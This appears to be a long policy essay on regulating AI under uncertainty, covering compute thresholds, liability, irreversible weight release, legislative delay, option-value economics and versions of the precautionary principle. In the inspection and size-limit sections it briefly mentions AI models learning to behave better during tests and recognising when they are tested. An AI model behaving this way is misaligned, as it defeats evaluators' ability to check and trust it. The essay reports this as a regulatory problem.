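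Few outsiders can build a model comparable to the leading ones, because the cost of training one has grown by a factor of about 3.5 a year since 2020. Companies also keep models that are more capable than the ones they sell, as OpenAI did with the research model behind the Hugging Face attack, so a regulator who studies only public products sees less advanced models than the companies already have.

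### Compute thresholds

A rule has to specify what it applies to. Parson lists AI among the technologies that are unusually hard to define, because one name covers many different activities. A broad definition burdens harmless software, while a narrow one is easy to evade. He gives the example of bans on cloning and stem-cell research, which scientists readily avoided by changing their methods slightly.

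Lawmakers in Europe and California have dealt with this uncertainty partly by basing rules on the amount of computation used to train a model. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, and its developer must then assess and reduce that risk. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, defines a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations.

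For most language models, a simple formula gives the approximate figure:

training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of adjustable values in the model, and D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) that it processes in training. Meta trained Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion such values, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, almost four times the European threshold.

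A developer can estimate a model's training compute before training starts, which gives compute a practical advantage over any test of ability. An accountant could check it from the number of chips and the hours they ran. A compute threshold also exempts universities and small firms, which can't afford such large training runs. The thresholds were based on the models of the time. When EU negotiators agreed on 10²⁵ operations in December 2023, GPT-4, at an estimated 2 × 10²⁵, was one of very few models above that level. California's figure matches the one in President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which exceeded the training compute of any model then known.

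Lawmakers want to limit harm, but compute affects it only indirectly. More compute usually lowers a model's average prediction error, lower error tends to bring more abilities, and some abilities make some harms more likely. Each of these links is imprecise, and two developments are making them more so.

Improvements in training efficiency make it hard to keep a compute threshold up to date. If the compute needed for a given level of performance falls threefold each year, a developer can match a model trained at a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP three years later with about 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP, less than a twentieth as much. Lawmakers who fear a particular ability, such as help with biological weapons, would have to cut the threshold by two-thirds every year and so include ever smaller developers. If they instead fear whatever the newest models might be able to do, they would have to raise it as training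 runs grow, to keep covering only the leading companies. A single threshold can't serve both purposes for long, even where the law allows officials to revise it.

Developers also increasingly let models use more computing power when they answer, which Bengio and colleagues warn may make training thresholds less effective. Producing one token takes roughly two operations per adjustable value in the model, so a model with 100 billion adjustable values needs about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to write a million tokens of reasoning about one problem. That may be enough to solve a problem the model would otherwise fail, but it is one fifty-millionth of the European threshold and doesn't count towards the training total.

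California's governor, Gavin Newsom, raised a similar objection in 2024 when he vetoed an earlier bill that also used the 10²⁶ threshold. He warned that smaller, specialised models could be just as dangerous. A year later he signed the present law, which has the same threshold but lighter duties. The two decisions are fairly consistent, because a wrong threshold does limited damage if it decides only which developers must publish safety plans. The same errors would be much more serious if it decided which models were safe enough to sell.

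### Standards and inspections

Once regulators know which products a rule covers, they normally set a limit. A limit on car exhaust works because scientists can measure the pollutants and know roughly what they do to people's lungs. Parson argues that most successes in environmental regulation have involved products that cause harm in familiar ways, though the products themselves may be new. With AI, regulators often have no quantity to measure and no agreed account of how such a quantity would relate to harm.

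Companies decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable, and Bengio and colleagues report that no established mechanism exists for checking these decisions before release. Some companies consider only marginal risk, which is the danger a new model adds to that from existing models. Small increases that seem reasonable for one release add up over many. If each of ten successive models makes some harm 10% more likely, that harm ends up about 2.6 times as likely as at the start.

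Setting a numerical standard too early is also risky, because a wrong standard can last. Genus and Stirling recount Collingridge's example of Robert Kehoe, the leading scientific authority on environmental lead in the 1930s, whose findings came to determine a mistaken safe exposure limit. Kehoe was also medical adviser to the company that sold the lead additive for petrol. Collingridge thought such errors survive when a few experts dominate a field and one side pays for most of the expertise. AI safety testing could have the same problem, since many of the people who know most about these models work for the companies that make them.

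Inspectors then have to check whether products meet the standard, and the evaluation gap makes this difficult. The Volkswagen scandal of 2015 is a close parallel. The company's diesel cars contained software that recognised an official emissions test and reduced pollution during it. Researchers exposed the difference by measuring exhaust on the road. Some of Volkswagen's engineers knew about the software, so investigators could learn about it from documents and interviews. If an AI model learns in training to behave better in tests, its developer may not know either, and investigators may find no documents that reveal it.

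### Liability and insurance

A government could make developers pay for the harm they cause instead of specifying safe behaviour in advance. This would address a market failure that Bengio and colleagues describe, in which companies spend too little on safety because much of the harm falls on other people. Suppose that delaying a release by a month would cost a developer $50 million and prevent an expected $80 million of harm to others. The developer would wait if it had to pay for all of that harm, but not if it paid for none.

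But people can claim compensation only if they can show who caused the harm. If victims in the example can prove only a quarter of the harm, the developer expects to pay $20 million and releases the model on time. The cause is likely to be hard to prove, because a harmful answer may result from the original training, a second company's changes, a third company's instructions or the user's request. Ordinary negligence and contract law already apply to AI companies, but Bengio and colleagues consider it uncertain whether these laws are adequate, especially as agents start to act with less supervision.

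Legislators can shift some of this burden. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products sold from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. It also lets a court presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the damage, when this is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. This helps claimants when the company holds the evidence, but it helps less when nobody can say what caused the harm, because the court then assigns the cost without knowing whether the developer could have prevented the harm.

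Liability is also limited by what a company can pay. If a developer worth $100 billion takes a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, the expected harm is $10 billion, but the developer's expected payment is at most $1 billion. Liability therefore gives developers the weakest incentive, relative to the harm, to prevent the largest disasters.

Insurers could in principle demand safer behaviour and raise premiums for companies that refuse. But they lack data on past losses from which to set premiums, and companies that use the same model could all suffer losses at once. Suppose an insurer covers 100 firms, each with a 1% chance per year of losing $1 million. If the losses are independent, the insurer will pay more than $5 million in fewer than one year in a thousand. If the firms all rely on one model and a fault hits them together, the average cost is the same, but in one year out of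 a hundred the insurer owes $100 million. It would have to hold about twenty times as much money in reserve or exclude such faults from the policy, which would leave firms uninsured against the most serious failures.

### Weights that nobody can recall

Regulators also rely on being able to fix mistakes later, for example by recalling a car or withdrawing a drug. When a model runs only on its developer's computers, the developer can add a filter, correct a fault or switch the model off for everyone within hours. Users can still resist a withdrawal. In August 2025 OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5, but so many users complained that it restored the older model for paying customers within days.

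Some companies release a model's weights, the adjustable numbers that determine how it behaves. Anyone can then download, copy and run the model on their own machines without contacting the developer. If someone later discovers a serious danger, the developer can delete the original and publish a safer version, but it can't delete other people's copies or make anyone update them. Users can also train away the model's built-in refusals, usually at a tiny fraction of the cost of the original training. In 2023, Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, but someone posted them publicly about a week later. Requests to take down individual copies could not remove them all.

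In Collingridge's terms, the mistake becomes practically impossible to correct once the weights are released. This doesn't mean that open release is usually a mistake. Bengio and colleagues point out that open models may allow more researchers to study highly capable systems, which would reduce the information asymmetry. People who depend on an open model also keep access to it if the company changes its plans. The largest models need expensive hardware, which for now limits who can run them. But developers can't take back weights they have released, so keeping them private for now leaves more options open.

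### Legislative time

Laws are hard to correct too. Bengio and colleagues write that models improve from month to month, while major legislation typically takes years. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the proposal said nothing specific about general-purpose models. ChatGPT appeared nineteen months later, and legislators had to add rules for such models while still negotiating the rest of the Act. It entered into force in August 2024.

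The EU AI Act's duties for "high-risk" uses, such as software that sorts job applicants, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Six days before that date, an amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI came into force and delayed them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices (*The National Law Review*, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The European Commission had proposed the delay largely because the technical standards that companies need to comply were not ready.

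The first postponement lasts sixteen months, longer than the thirteen months between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra. If the length of the tasks AI can complete keeps doubling every four to seven months, it will be 5 to 16 times as long by the end of the postponement. The first group of high-risk duties will have taken more than six and a half years to go from proposal to application.

The delay probably matters less than these figures suggest for the rules it affects. Employers have long sorted job applications, and a duty to keep records and let a person review the decision makes sense whichever model does the sorting. Rules that refer to what models can do, or how developers train them, go out of date much faster. More importantly, the delay leaves people affected by high-risk systems without the protections for another sixteen months, and regulators without the evidence that enforcement would have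 produced.

### How well the dilemma fits past technologies

Collingridge's dilemma would make regulation pointless if it always held, but the assumptions behind it have failed in several historical cases. *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (2010) identifies three of these assumptions, about timing, knowledge and power, and questions them all.

People sometimes foresee a harm long before they act on it. Needleman and Gee's *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'* describes a 1925 hearing in the US at which many experts warned that lead in petrol was likely to damage health. Researchers at General Motors knew of other additives that stopped engines knocking but believed that lead would make more money, according to Environmental History's *Ethyl lead gas history*. Countries began to phase out leaded petrol only in the 1970s, and Algeria, the last to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021.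 The delay came from a lack of will or power to act. Climate change is similar, since scientists have understood its basic mechanism for more than a century.

Societies have also changed technologies that were already in wide use. Parson points out that governments let millions of polluting cars onto the road and then made manufacturers clean them up. Chemists discovered in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons, by then common in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy ozone, and countries agreed in 1987 to cut their use. Regulation caught up in both cases, but Parson adds that catching up works only if the damage builds gradually and people can reverse it, or at least stop it, in time.

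Parson's most interesting cases are aviation and nuclear power, where people controlled a danger without fully understanding it. Nobody could calculate every way a reactor might fail, so engineers added several layers of protection. They could do this because there were few reactors, competent organisations ran them, and almost everyone agreed that a meltdown had to be prevented. Parson cites estimates that Chernobyl killed about 35 people soon afterwards and will eventually cause about 4,000 cancer deaths, compared with 13,200 deaths from coal-fired electricity in the US in 2010 alone. The cancer estimates vary widely, and he accepts that a few decades without a worse accident may not be enough to prove that such rare risks are under control.

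In the 1970s, biologists paused early experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, assessed the danger, and resumed under stricter laboratory rules. The pause was easy to organise because public agencies funded much of the research and the scientists formed a small community. AI developers, by contrast, are competing private companies, and governments see AI as a matter of national strength, so any company or country that pauses alone may lose ground to those that don't.

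Only a few companies can train the most capable AI models, and they do it in large data centres that are hard to hide. As with nuclear power, a government that wanted layers of protection would know where to put them. But Parson, writing about ten years ago, placed AI among the hardest technologies to control, because its effects depend so much on what people choose to do with it. His example was gene editing, for which basic kits were starting to go on sale for about $200. Once hobbyists everywhere have such tools, he argued, governments can only intervene earlier in the research or hope for the best. The same problem arises with AI when a developer publishes a model's weights.

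## When to act: the value of waiting and of small trials

A government has a reason to postpone a decision it cannot reverse, such as letting a company publish a model's weights. Economists worked out in the 1970s how to value the delay. Its value depends on what people will learn in the meantime, and can be zero.

### An example with two periods

Suppose that adopting a new technology everywhere is irreversible and earns 10 in each of two periods. There is a 20% chance that the technology is harmful, in which case adopting it in either period also causes a loss of 80.

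Adopting now is worth 20 − 0.2 × 80 = 4, so a regulator who had to choose now or never would adopt the technology. But she can wait. If she learns before the second period whether the technology is safe, she adopts it only if it is, which gives an expected value of 0.8 × 10 = 8. If she doesn't learn this, the expected loss of 16 exceeds the gain of 10, so she rejects the technology and gets 0.

Her other option is a trial at one-tenth scale, which she can stop if it goes badly. The trial earns 1 and has an expected loss of 1.6. If it reveals the truth, she again gets 8 on average in the second period, for a total of 7.4.

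| Choice | If safe (80%) | If harmful (20%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt now | 20 | −60 | 4 |
| Wait, and the truth emerges | 10 | 0 | 8 |
| Wait, and it does not | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Trial that reveals the truth | 11 | −7 | 7.4 |

Neither waiting nor the trial is certain to settle the question. If the truth emerges during the wait with probability q, waiting is worth 8q and beats adopting now when q is above 50%. If the trial reveals the truth with probability r, it is worth 8r − 0.6 and beats adopting now when r is above 57.5%. To be worth its risks, the trial must also beat waiting, which requires r to exceed q by more than 7.5 percentage points.

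### Quasi-option value

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied this kind of choice for a stretch of wilderness that someone wants to develop. Preserving it for now keeps both options open, and the owner may later learn how valuable the wilderness is. They called the value that this learning adds to preservation "quasi-option value". Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, discussed a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. He proved that planners who replace uncertain quantities with their averages make irreversible choices too often, even if they don't mind risk.

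The regulator in the example would make this mistake if she treated the loss as fixed at 16. Adopting in the second period would then always seem to lose 6, so she would value waiting at 0 and adopt now. *Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) defines the quasi-option value as the value of waiting with the prospect of learning, minus its value without that prospect. Here it is 8 − 0 = 8.

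Quasi-option value is never negative, but it can be too small to justify waiting. If the technology earned 30 per period instead of 10, adopting now would be worth 44. Waiting would be worth 24 with learning and 14 without it. The quasi-option value would be 10, but the regulator should still adopt immediately. Fisher and Hanemann wrote partly to correct an economist who had confused quasi-option value with the overall advantage of waiting, and people who say that a pause "preserves option value" can easily make the same mistake.

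Quasi-option value exists only where uncertainty and irreversibility come with a chance to learn, as the OECD points out in its guidance on cost-benefit analysis, so a pause during which nobody studies anything has none.

### Where the knowledge comes from

Arrow and Fisher assumed that information arrives with time, whether or not anyone develops the land. Fisher and Hanemann call this independent learning, and contrast it with dependent learning, in which information comes only from development. An oil company, for example, may have to drill exploratory wells to learn whether a field off the California coast holds enough oil to be worth extracting. Dependent learning strengthens the case for some development.

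In the two-period example, dependent learning makes q zero, so waiting is worth nothing and the choice is between running the trial and adopting now. Two regulators who agree on the benefits, the size of the possible loss and its probability can still reach opposite conclusions if one expects researchers to find the answer and the other expects that only users will find it.

People can sometimes learn about an action's effects without anyone taking it, and sometimes only after someone does. Fisher and Hanemann thought the first kind of learning was more common in environmental disputes, since biologists can study the medicinal uses of wild plants without anyone clearing the forest. Both kinds occur with AI. Hong and colleagues could test whether models help novices in a biology laboratory without anyone releasing a new model, but nobody could have learned from a laboratory how AI affects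 the hiring of young programmers.

### When expecting to learn is no reason for caution

The example assumes that adoption is all or nothing and that a loss of 1 is equally bad whether society is rich or poor. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, dropped both assumptions. They considered a product whose harm depends on its total use over time, as with carbon dioxide or asbestos. They asked whether a society that expects new research results before the second period should use less of the product now than a society that has the same beliefs about the danger but expects no new results.

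Research has two opposing effects on how much of a product society uses today. It lets society adjust later, using a lot if the product seems safe and little if it does not. This makes society better off on average, so it has less need to hold back now. But society's future also becomes more variable, because its exposure will depend on what the research finds. That gives people who save more when their future is less certain a reason to use less of the product today.

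The balance depends on how wellbeing v rises with consumption c. Economists measure aversion to risk by A = −v″/v′, and the tendency to save against an uncertain future, which they call prudence, by P = −v‴/v″. Gollier and colleagues prove that, for small risks and for risks with only two possible levels of harm, expected learning justifies using less now only if P is at least 2A. In the most common formula for wellbeing,

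v(c) = c^(1−γ) / (1 − γ)

A is γ/c and P is (γ + 1)/c, so the condition becomes γ ≤ 1, where γ is a person's relative risk aversion. Published estimates of γ range from 0.1 to 100, and it would have to be about 30 to explain why shares have paid so much more than safe bonds. If γ is above 1, the prospect of better science is a reason to use more of the product now.

Irreversibility adds a separate reason to use less. In a simulation with γ = 0.5, going from no information to fairly good information reduced first-period use from 10 to 4. First-period use fell below 2 when society could not remove the product it had already used. With γ = 2, the two effects worked in opposite directions, and more information sometimes raised use and sometimes lowered it. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* similarly finds that irreversibility favours caution in more cases than economists had recognised,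 but not when people are very unwilling to shift consumption between periods (a high γ in the formula above).

These results concern whether expected learning adds to the case for caution. Both societies might still have good reason to limit a dangerous product strictly. The results apply best to AI harms that build up with use, such as a gradual loss of skills. They apply less well to a single irreversible step, such as publishing a model's weights, where Arrow and Fisher's argument still holds. But they rule out the common argument that society should do less for the next five years because scientists will know more by then.

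### Learning by waiting

The best-known economic model of AI adoption under uncertainty supports slow adoption. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) describes an economy with many sectors, each of which can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have a disastrous use, such as disinformation that damages democracy or attacks on computer systems. If it does, every sector using it suffers damage in proportion to the technology's capability, and some sectors cannot switch back.

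Society learns only from the passage of time. If μ is the probability that a disaster is coming, and disasters that are coming arrive at a rate λ, then each year without one makes people more optimistic:

dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ)

In the numerical example, μ starts at 20% and λ is 5% a year, so a disaster that is coming takes 20 years to arrive on average. By this formula, μ falls to about 8% after 20 quiet years and about 3% after 40. The example also assumes that half the sectors that adopt cannot switch back, and that the yearly damage in a sector is between one and five times its output. The best plan is to start with the sectors where the potential damage is smallest and add others slowly, then faster as the danger recedes. If the new technology improves by 2.6% a year, compared with 2% for the old one, this plan reaches full adoption in about 40 years. If it improves by 3.8%, full adoption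 takes almost 60.

A better technology should spread more slowly for two reasons. First, the damage grows with the technology's abilities. At a 4% annual discount rate, a permanent loss that starts at 1 a year and grows at 2.6% is equivalent to losing 1/(0.04 − 0.026), or about 71, today. If it grows at 3.8%, it is equivalent to losing 500. Second, delay sacrifices relatively little when most of the benefit lies far in the future. The first 40 years account for about 43% of the technology's total discounted output at the lower growth rate but only about 8% at the higher one.

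The figures of 40 and 60 years depend heavily on a small gap between the growth rate and the discount rate, and Acemoglu and Lensman say there is huge uncertainty about the right values. If the damage in a sector would be smaller than what the new technology produces there, the result reverses and faster improvement justifies faster adoption.

The argument about firms is stronger. A firm that bears only part of the damage will adopt the technology too early, and the wrong sectors may adopt it first. Disinformation, for example, could be disastrous for democracy and still profitable for a social media company. A tax on using the technology can correct this if the government sets a different rate for each sector. A single rate slows adoption in every sector but cannot change which sectors adopt first.

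A government that cannot tailor the tax could let low-risk sectors adopt AI freely and make high-risk ones wait until a set date. Acemoglu and Lensman call this a regulatory sandbox, though the term more often means a supervised trial, and prove that some version of it is always better than leaving firms alone. The EU's AI Act similarly puts stricter duties on high-risk uses, but it generally does not make them wait until a set date.

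### Learning by using

The economist Joshua Gans objects to the assumption that time alone reveals the danger. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), he assumes that the chance of discovering a real harm in a given period equals the share of the economy that has adopted AI. A real harm has a 10% chance of being discovered if a tenth of the economy uses AI, and is certain to be discovered if all of it does.

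Suppose that AI brings a benefit of 10 in each of two periods, that there is a 30% chance it is unsafe and also does damage of 40 in each, and that society can abandon it after the first. Adopting AI for one period loses 2 on average. But society also learns in that period whether AI is safe, and there is a 70% chance that it can keep using AI and gain another 10. Adoption is therefore worth −2 + 7 = 5 on average. So even a planner who expects a loss in the first period should adopt AI everywhere at once to learn whether it is safe.

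If nobody can abandon AI once they have adopted it, the chance to learn from its use makes partial adoption more attractive to the planner. With the same benefit and damage but a 20% chance of harm, a planner who expected to learn nothing would adopt AI everywhere, while one who expects to learn from use should start with about two-thirds of the economy. If the chance of harm is 26%, the planner who expected to learn nothing would refuse AI entirely, while the one who expects to learn should start with a little under half the economy. Gans compares these results with what he calls "lab learning", in which researchers can find a harm before anyone adopts the technology.

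| How people learn | Adoption reversible | Adoption irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| By using AI | Adopt faster | Slower if optimistic, faster if pessimistic |
| In the laboratory | No change | Slower if optimistic, no change if pessimistic |

The entries describe how the prospect of learning changes adoption in the first period. Before any evidence arrives, an optimistic planner expects AI to do more good than harm. A very pessimistic planner would adopt nothing even with the prospect of learning.

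Both papers use schools as an example. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that once secondary schools rely on chatbots, it may be impossible to remove them, even if they turn out to harm learning. Gans points out that a laboratory experiment could detect an immediate effect, such as students losing motivation because AI makes assessment harder, but not how students and teachers adapt over several years. If both are right, AI in schools belongs in the top right cell of the table, and the sensible policy is to introduce it in some schools and compare them with schools that don't have it.

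Learning through use helps only if someone can act on the result. Gans suggests preparing, for example by investing in computer security and tools against misinformation. In a later model, Gans finds that holding companies liable for harm often works better than restricting them beforehand. That seems reasonable only for harms that courts can trace to a company and that the company can pay for.

### The case for staged release

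A trial is valuable mainly because developers can learn a lot while exposing few people. A product that is used 10 million times a day and fails once in 10,000 uses will fail about 1,000 times on the first day of a full release. If the developer starts with 1% of users, it should see about 10 failures, enough to notice the problem if staff are looking for it. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, Gans (2024) recommends such small experiments instead of a pause, so that people can find harms while they can still limit the damage.

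His formal model is less favourable to small trials than his article. If the chance of finding a harm equals the trial's share of full use, a trial at one-tenth scale misses a real harm nine times in ten. In the example at the start of this section, a clean result from such a trial would lower the chance of harm only from 20% to about 18%. Adopting in the second period would still lose money on average, so the trial would cost 0.6 without changing the decision. Fisher and Hanemann had written more generally in 1985 that the policy implications depend on exactly how much development it takes to produce the information. Staged release therefore suits harms that a few cases can reveal.

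A small trial must also be reversible. A company that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it from the first 1% of users. If the company instead publishes the model's weights in stages, it cannot withdraw any of them. OpenAI published its language model GPT-2 in stages in 2019, starting with the smallest version in February and looking for misuse before releasing each larger one. Two computer scientists published their own copy of the largest version in August, about three months before OpenAI released the original.

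### Rivals who do not wait

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, each sector has one firm, so no firm loses its market by waiting. Suppose instead that, in the two-period example, two companies share the market equally and each pays for a quarter of the harm it causes. Each earns 5 per period and expects to pay 2 in total, so it gains 8 by adopting now. If it waits to learn the truth, it gains 4 if its customers are still there and less if they have gone to the other company. Society gains 2 if the company adopts now and 4 if it adopts after waiting. Gollier and Treich (2003) conclude more generally that precautionary policies are unlikely to emerge in a competitive economy.

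Bryan and Teodoridis (2024), in *Balancing market innovation incentives and regulation in AI*, describe the same incentive among AI companies, which gain from being first to market and may not have to pay for the damage if the product proves dangerous. Countries face a slightly different problem, because a country that waits while others adopt can learn from their experience. Waiting may therefore be attractive to a small country, but it doesn't work if every country does it or if the harm crosses borders.

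### Harms that a trial cannot find

Some harms, such as a fault that hits every bank on the same day, appear only when nearly everyone uses the same system. If the loss of 80 in the example were of this kind, the one-tenth trial would earn 1, do no damage and leave the chance of harm at 20%. A regulator who took the clean result as proof of safety and approved full adoption would expect to lose 6 in the second period, or 5 overall after counting the trial's gain. Limiting how many critical services can depend on one model, or simulating a shared failure, would help her more than running a longer trial.

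### The cost of delay

A delay also gives up more benefit if the technology would have been useful for a long time. If the technology in the example lasts five periods instead of two, adopting now is worth 50 − 16 = 34 and waiting to learn the truth is worth 0.8 × 40 = 32, so adopting now is better. This holds only if the harm is a single loss of 80. If the harm is instead a loss of 40 in every period, adopting now is worth 10 and waiting is still worth 32. Acemoglu and Lensman assume lasting damage, which is partly why they favour such long delays.

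Economists who add up discounted output also treat a benefit to someone in the next century as a substitute for one today, but a patient who needs a new drug within five years cannot benefit from one that arrives next century. *Adding important nuances to preserve option value arguments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that some opportunities disappear during a delay, so waiting may eliminate the choice it was meant to preserve.

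### Restrictions can be irreversible too

Controls on a technology, like its adoption, can be hard to undo. Gollier and colleagues cite the economist Charles Kolstad, who noted that a society that builds pollution controls and then learns that the pollution is nearly harmless cannot get its money back. In that case, the prospect of learning more is a reason to postpone the controls.

Bryan and Teodoridis give the example of nuclear power. In the 1950s researchers were working on dozens of reactor types that differed greatly in safety and efficiency. By 1962 the US Atomic Energy Commission accepted applications only for "proven reactor concepts", and safety rules also came to favour those designs. Light-water reactors then dominated worldwide, although people at the time did not consider them the most promising for safety or efficiency. Developers are only now returning to some of the alternatives,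 such as molten-salt reactors. Regulators were probably not the only cause, since Gans cites earlier work by Bryan that traces the choice of reactor to military priorities.

Bryan and Teodoridis fear a similar result if governments limit the size of AI models. They cite growing evidence that more complex models may be easier to understand and steer, in which case a size limit would block the safer technology. That evidence is disputed, and larger models may also be better at recognising when they are being tested. The quasi-option argument therefore applies both for and against a limit, and a regulator has to judge which mistake would be harder to correct. A government can lift a size limit within months, but nobody can recall published weights. If the limit has stood for twenty years, however, as the reactor rules did, the researchers who knew how to build the alternative may have retired.

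## The precautionary principle and its critics

The arguments about waiting and trials all started from a probability of harm, such as 20%. A regulator of a new technology often has no such number, and the precautionary principle is the best-known proposal for deciding without one. The idea comes from West German environmental policy of the 1970s and spread to the rest of the world through treaties. In 1987, for example, the states around the North Sea agreed that they might have to control the most dangerous pollutants before there was clear proof of damage. Lawyers and philosophers have since written so many versions of the principle that its critics and defenders are often talking about different rules.

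### Three versions

Under nearly every version of the precautionary principle, someone should respond in a certain way if there is strong enough evidence of a serious enough threat of harm. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* explains, the versions differ in the threat, the level of evidence and the response they specify.

The most quoted version of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Under it, governments facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage to the environment may not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. It rules out only that reason, so a government still complies if it does nothing because the measure costs too much or because another problem is more urgent.

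In 1998 about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists met at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin, and wrote a stronger version of the principle. The Science and Environmental Health Network, an advocacy group, convened the meeting and published the *Wingspread Statement*. Under this version, any threat of harm to health or the environment calls for precautionary measures, even if scientists have not fully established cause and effect. The proponent of the activity, rather than the public, bears the burden of proof.

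A duty to act and a shifted burden of proof are separate demands. A law could oblige officials to restrict a suspect product and still leave them to gather the evidence against it. The burden of proof determines what happens when the evidence is inconclusive and affects how much evidence is gathered. A company that must show its product is safe has a reason to study it, while one that can sell until someone proves harm may prefer not to know. Most defenders ask only that the company meet a set standard, though critics often assume it would have to prove safety with absolute certainty. The Sierra Club's *We support the precautionary principle* (2001) is closer to what critics assume. It calls for proponents to prove "harmlessness", and it repeats the Rio wording without "cost-effective".

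The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) sets much stricter conditions for precaution. The EU was in a trade dispute over beef from hormone-treated cattle at the time, and the Commission wanted to show that the principle was not a disguise for protectionism. Officials may invoke the principle only after someone has identified a potentially dangerous effect and scientists have evaluated the evidence but could not determine the risk. Any measures must be proportionate, consistent with similar measures and open to review, and officials must examine the costs and benefits of both acting and not acting. They may also decide to fund research, warn the public or do nothing.

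| Version | Threat | Evidence | Response | Burden of proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rio (1992) | Serious or irreversible environmental damage | Short of full certainty | Do not use uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures | Not mentioned |
| Wingspread (1998) | Any harm to health or the environment | Cause and effect not fully established | Take precautionary measures | On the proponent |
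| European Commission (2000) | Effects that may breach the EU's chosen level of protection | A known hazard and a scientific evaluation that leaves the risk uncertain | Proportionate, reviewable measures, or none | Decided case by case |

EU law already makes companies show that drugs, pesticides and food additives are safe before selling them, but the Commission declined to make this a general rule. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2015), most experts agree that the precautionary principle does not in itself call for bans or for reversing the burden of proof. Critics who describe it as a ban on everything not yet proven safe are therefore attacking something close to the Wingspread version, not the one the EU adopted. Whether AI developers should carry the burden of proof is a separate dispute.

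### Choosing without probabilities

None of the three versions specifies which measure a regulator should choose, so philosophers have tried to turn the principle into an exact rule. Suppose a regulator can permit a technology, allow it in stages or prohibit it, and has no idea how likely the technology is to be harmful. The payoffs below are invented.

| Option | If benign | If harmful | Worst payoff | Largest regret |
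|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permit | +100 | −1,000 | −1,000 | 1,000 |
| Staged use | +60 | −80 | −80 | 80 |
| Prohibit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

The maximin rule selects the option with the best worst case, which here is prohibition. The minimax regret rule selects the option with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is how much worse an option does than the best option would have done in the same circumstances. If the technology is benign, a regulator who prohibited it has missed a gain of 100. With staged use, her regret is at most the loss of 80 that prohibition would have avoided, so this rule selects staged use.

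If she did have a probability of harm p, she could compare expected values:

permit: 100 − 1,100p

staged use: 60 − 140p

prohibit: 0

Permission is best when p is below about 4%, staged use when it is between about 4% and 43%, and prohibition when it is higher. Experts who put p at 10% and 40% would therefore both recommend staged use, but one who put it at 2% would recommend permission.

She may be able to give a range for p even if she can't give a single number. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* describes two ways to justify attention to the worst case. One is to give extra weight to bad outcomes even when their probabilities are known. The other is to decide as if the probabilities one can't pin down are unfavourable. Under the second approach, if she thinks p lies between 1% and 10%, she uses 10%, and staged use is best, with an expected value of 46. If she can't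 rule out anything up to 50%, staged use has an expected value of −10 and she prohibits the technology. If she can't rule out any probability at all, the method becomes maximin.

Maximin ignores the size of the benefits. If a benign technology were worth a million instead of 100, the rule would still select prohibition. Minimax regret does count forgone benefits, but it has the defect that adding an option can change its choice among the existing ones. Suppose the regulator learns of a fourth option, which is to prohibit the technology and build defences in case others release it. Its payoff is −50 if the technology is benign and +50 if it is harmful. The largest regret from staged use rises to 130, because the new option would have yielded 50 in the harmful case. The largest regret from prohibition stays at 100, and that of the new option is 150. The rule now selects plain prohibition, although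 the payoffs of the original three options have not changed.

People also disagree about which of these rules expresses precaution. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson imagines a lake that is dying for unknown reasons. Adding a chemical might save it but would harm the animals that drink the water, and the lake might recover or die with or without the chemical. He values the lake's death at −12 and the harm to the animals at −5. The worst outcome with treatment is a dead lake and sick animals, at −17, compared with −12 without treatment, so the maximin choice is to leave the lake alone. The minimax regret choice is to treat it, because the greatest possible regret is 5 with treatment and 7 without it. Hansson thinks that leaving the lake alone is the precautionary choice. Other authors prefer minimax regret, partly because it takes some account of the benefits lost through precaution.

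### When the worst case should decide

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner argued in 2006 that maximin is reasonable only in certain situations. He took his conditions from John Rawls, who had used a similar argument in his theory of justice. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists four:

- Nobody can estimate the probabilities reliably.
- The decision-makers care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
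- The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes.
- The outcomes are realistic threats.

Home insurance is his everyday example. The owner gives up a premium she will hardly miss and avoids a loss that would ruin her. In the table above, the conditions rule out permission if a loss of 1,000 is unacceptable. They do not clearly favour prohibition over staged use, because a loss of 80 may be bearable and people who need the technology will care about a gain of 60.

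Gardiner's second condition is probably the hardest to satisfy for AI as a whole, since many people expect large benefits in medicine and science. It is easier to satisfy for narrower decisions, and the worst case deserves the most weight when a safer option sacrifices few benefits. For example, a company that keeps a model's weights private still gives users most of what they want.

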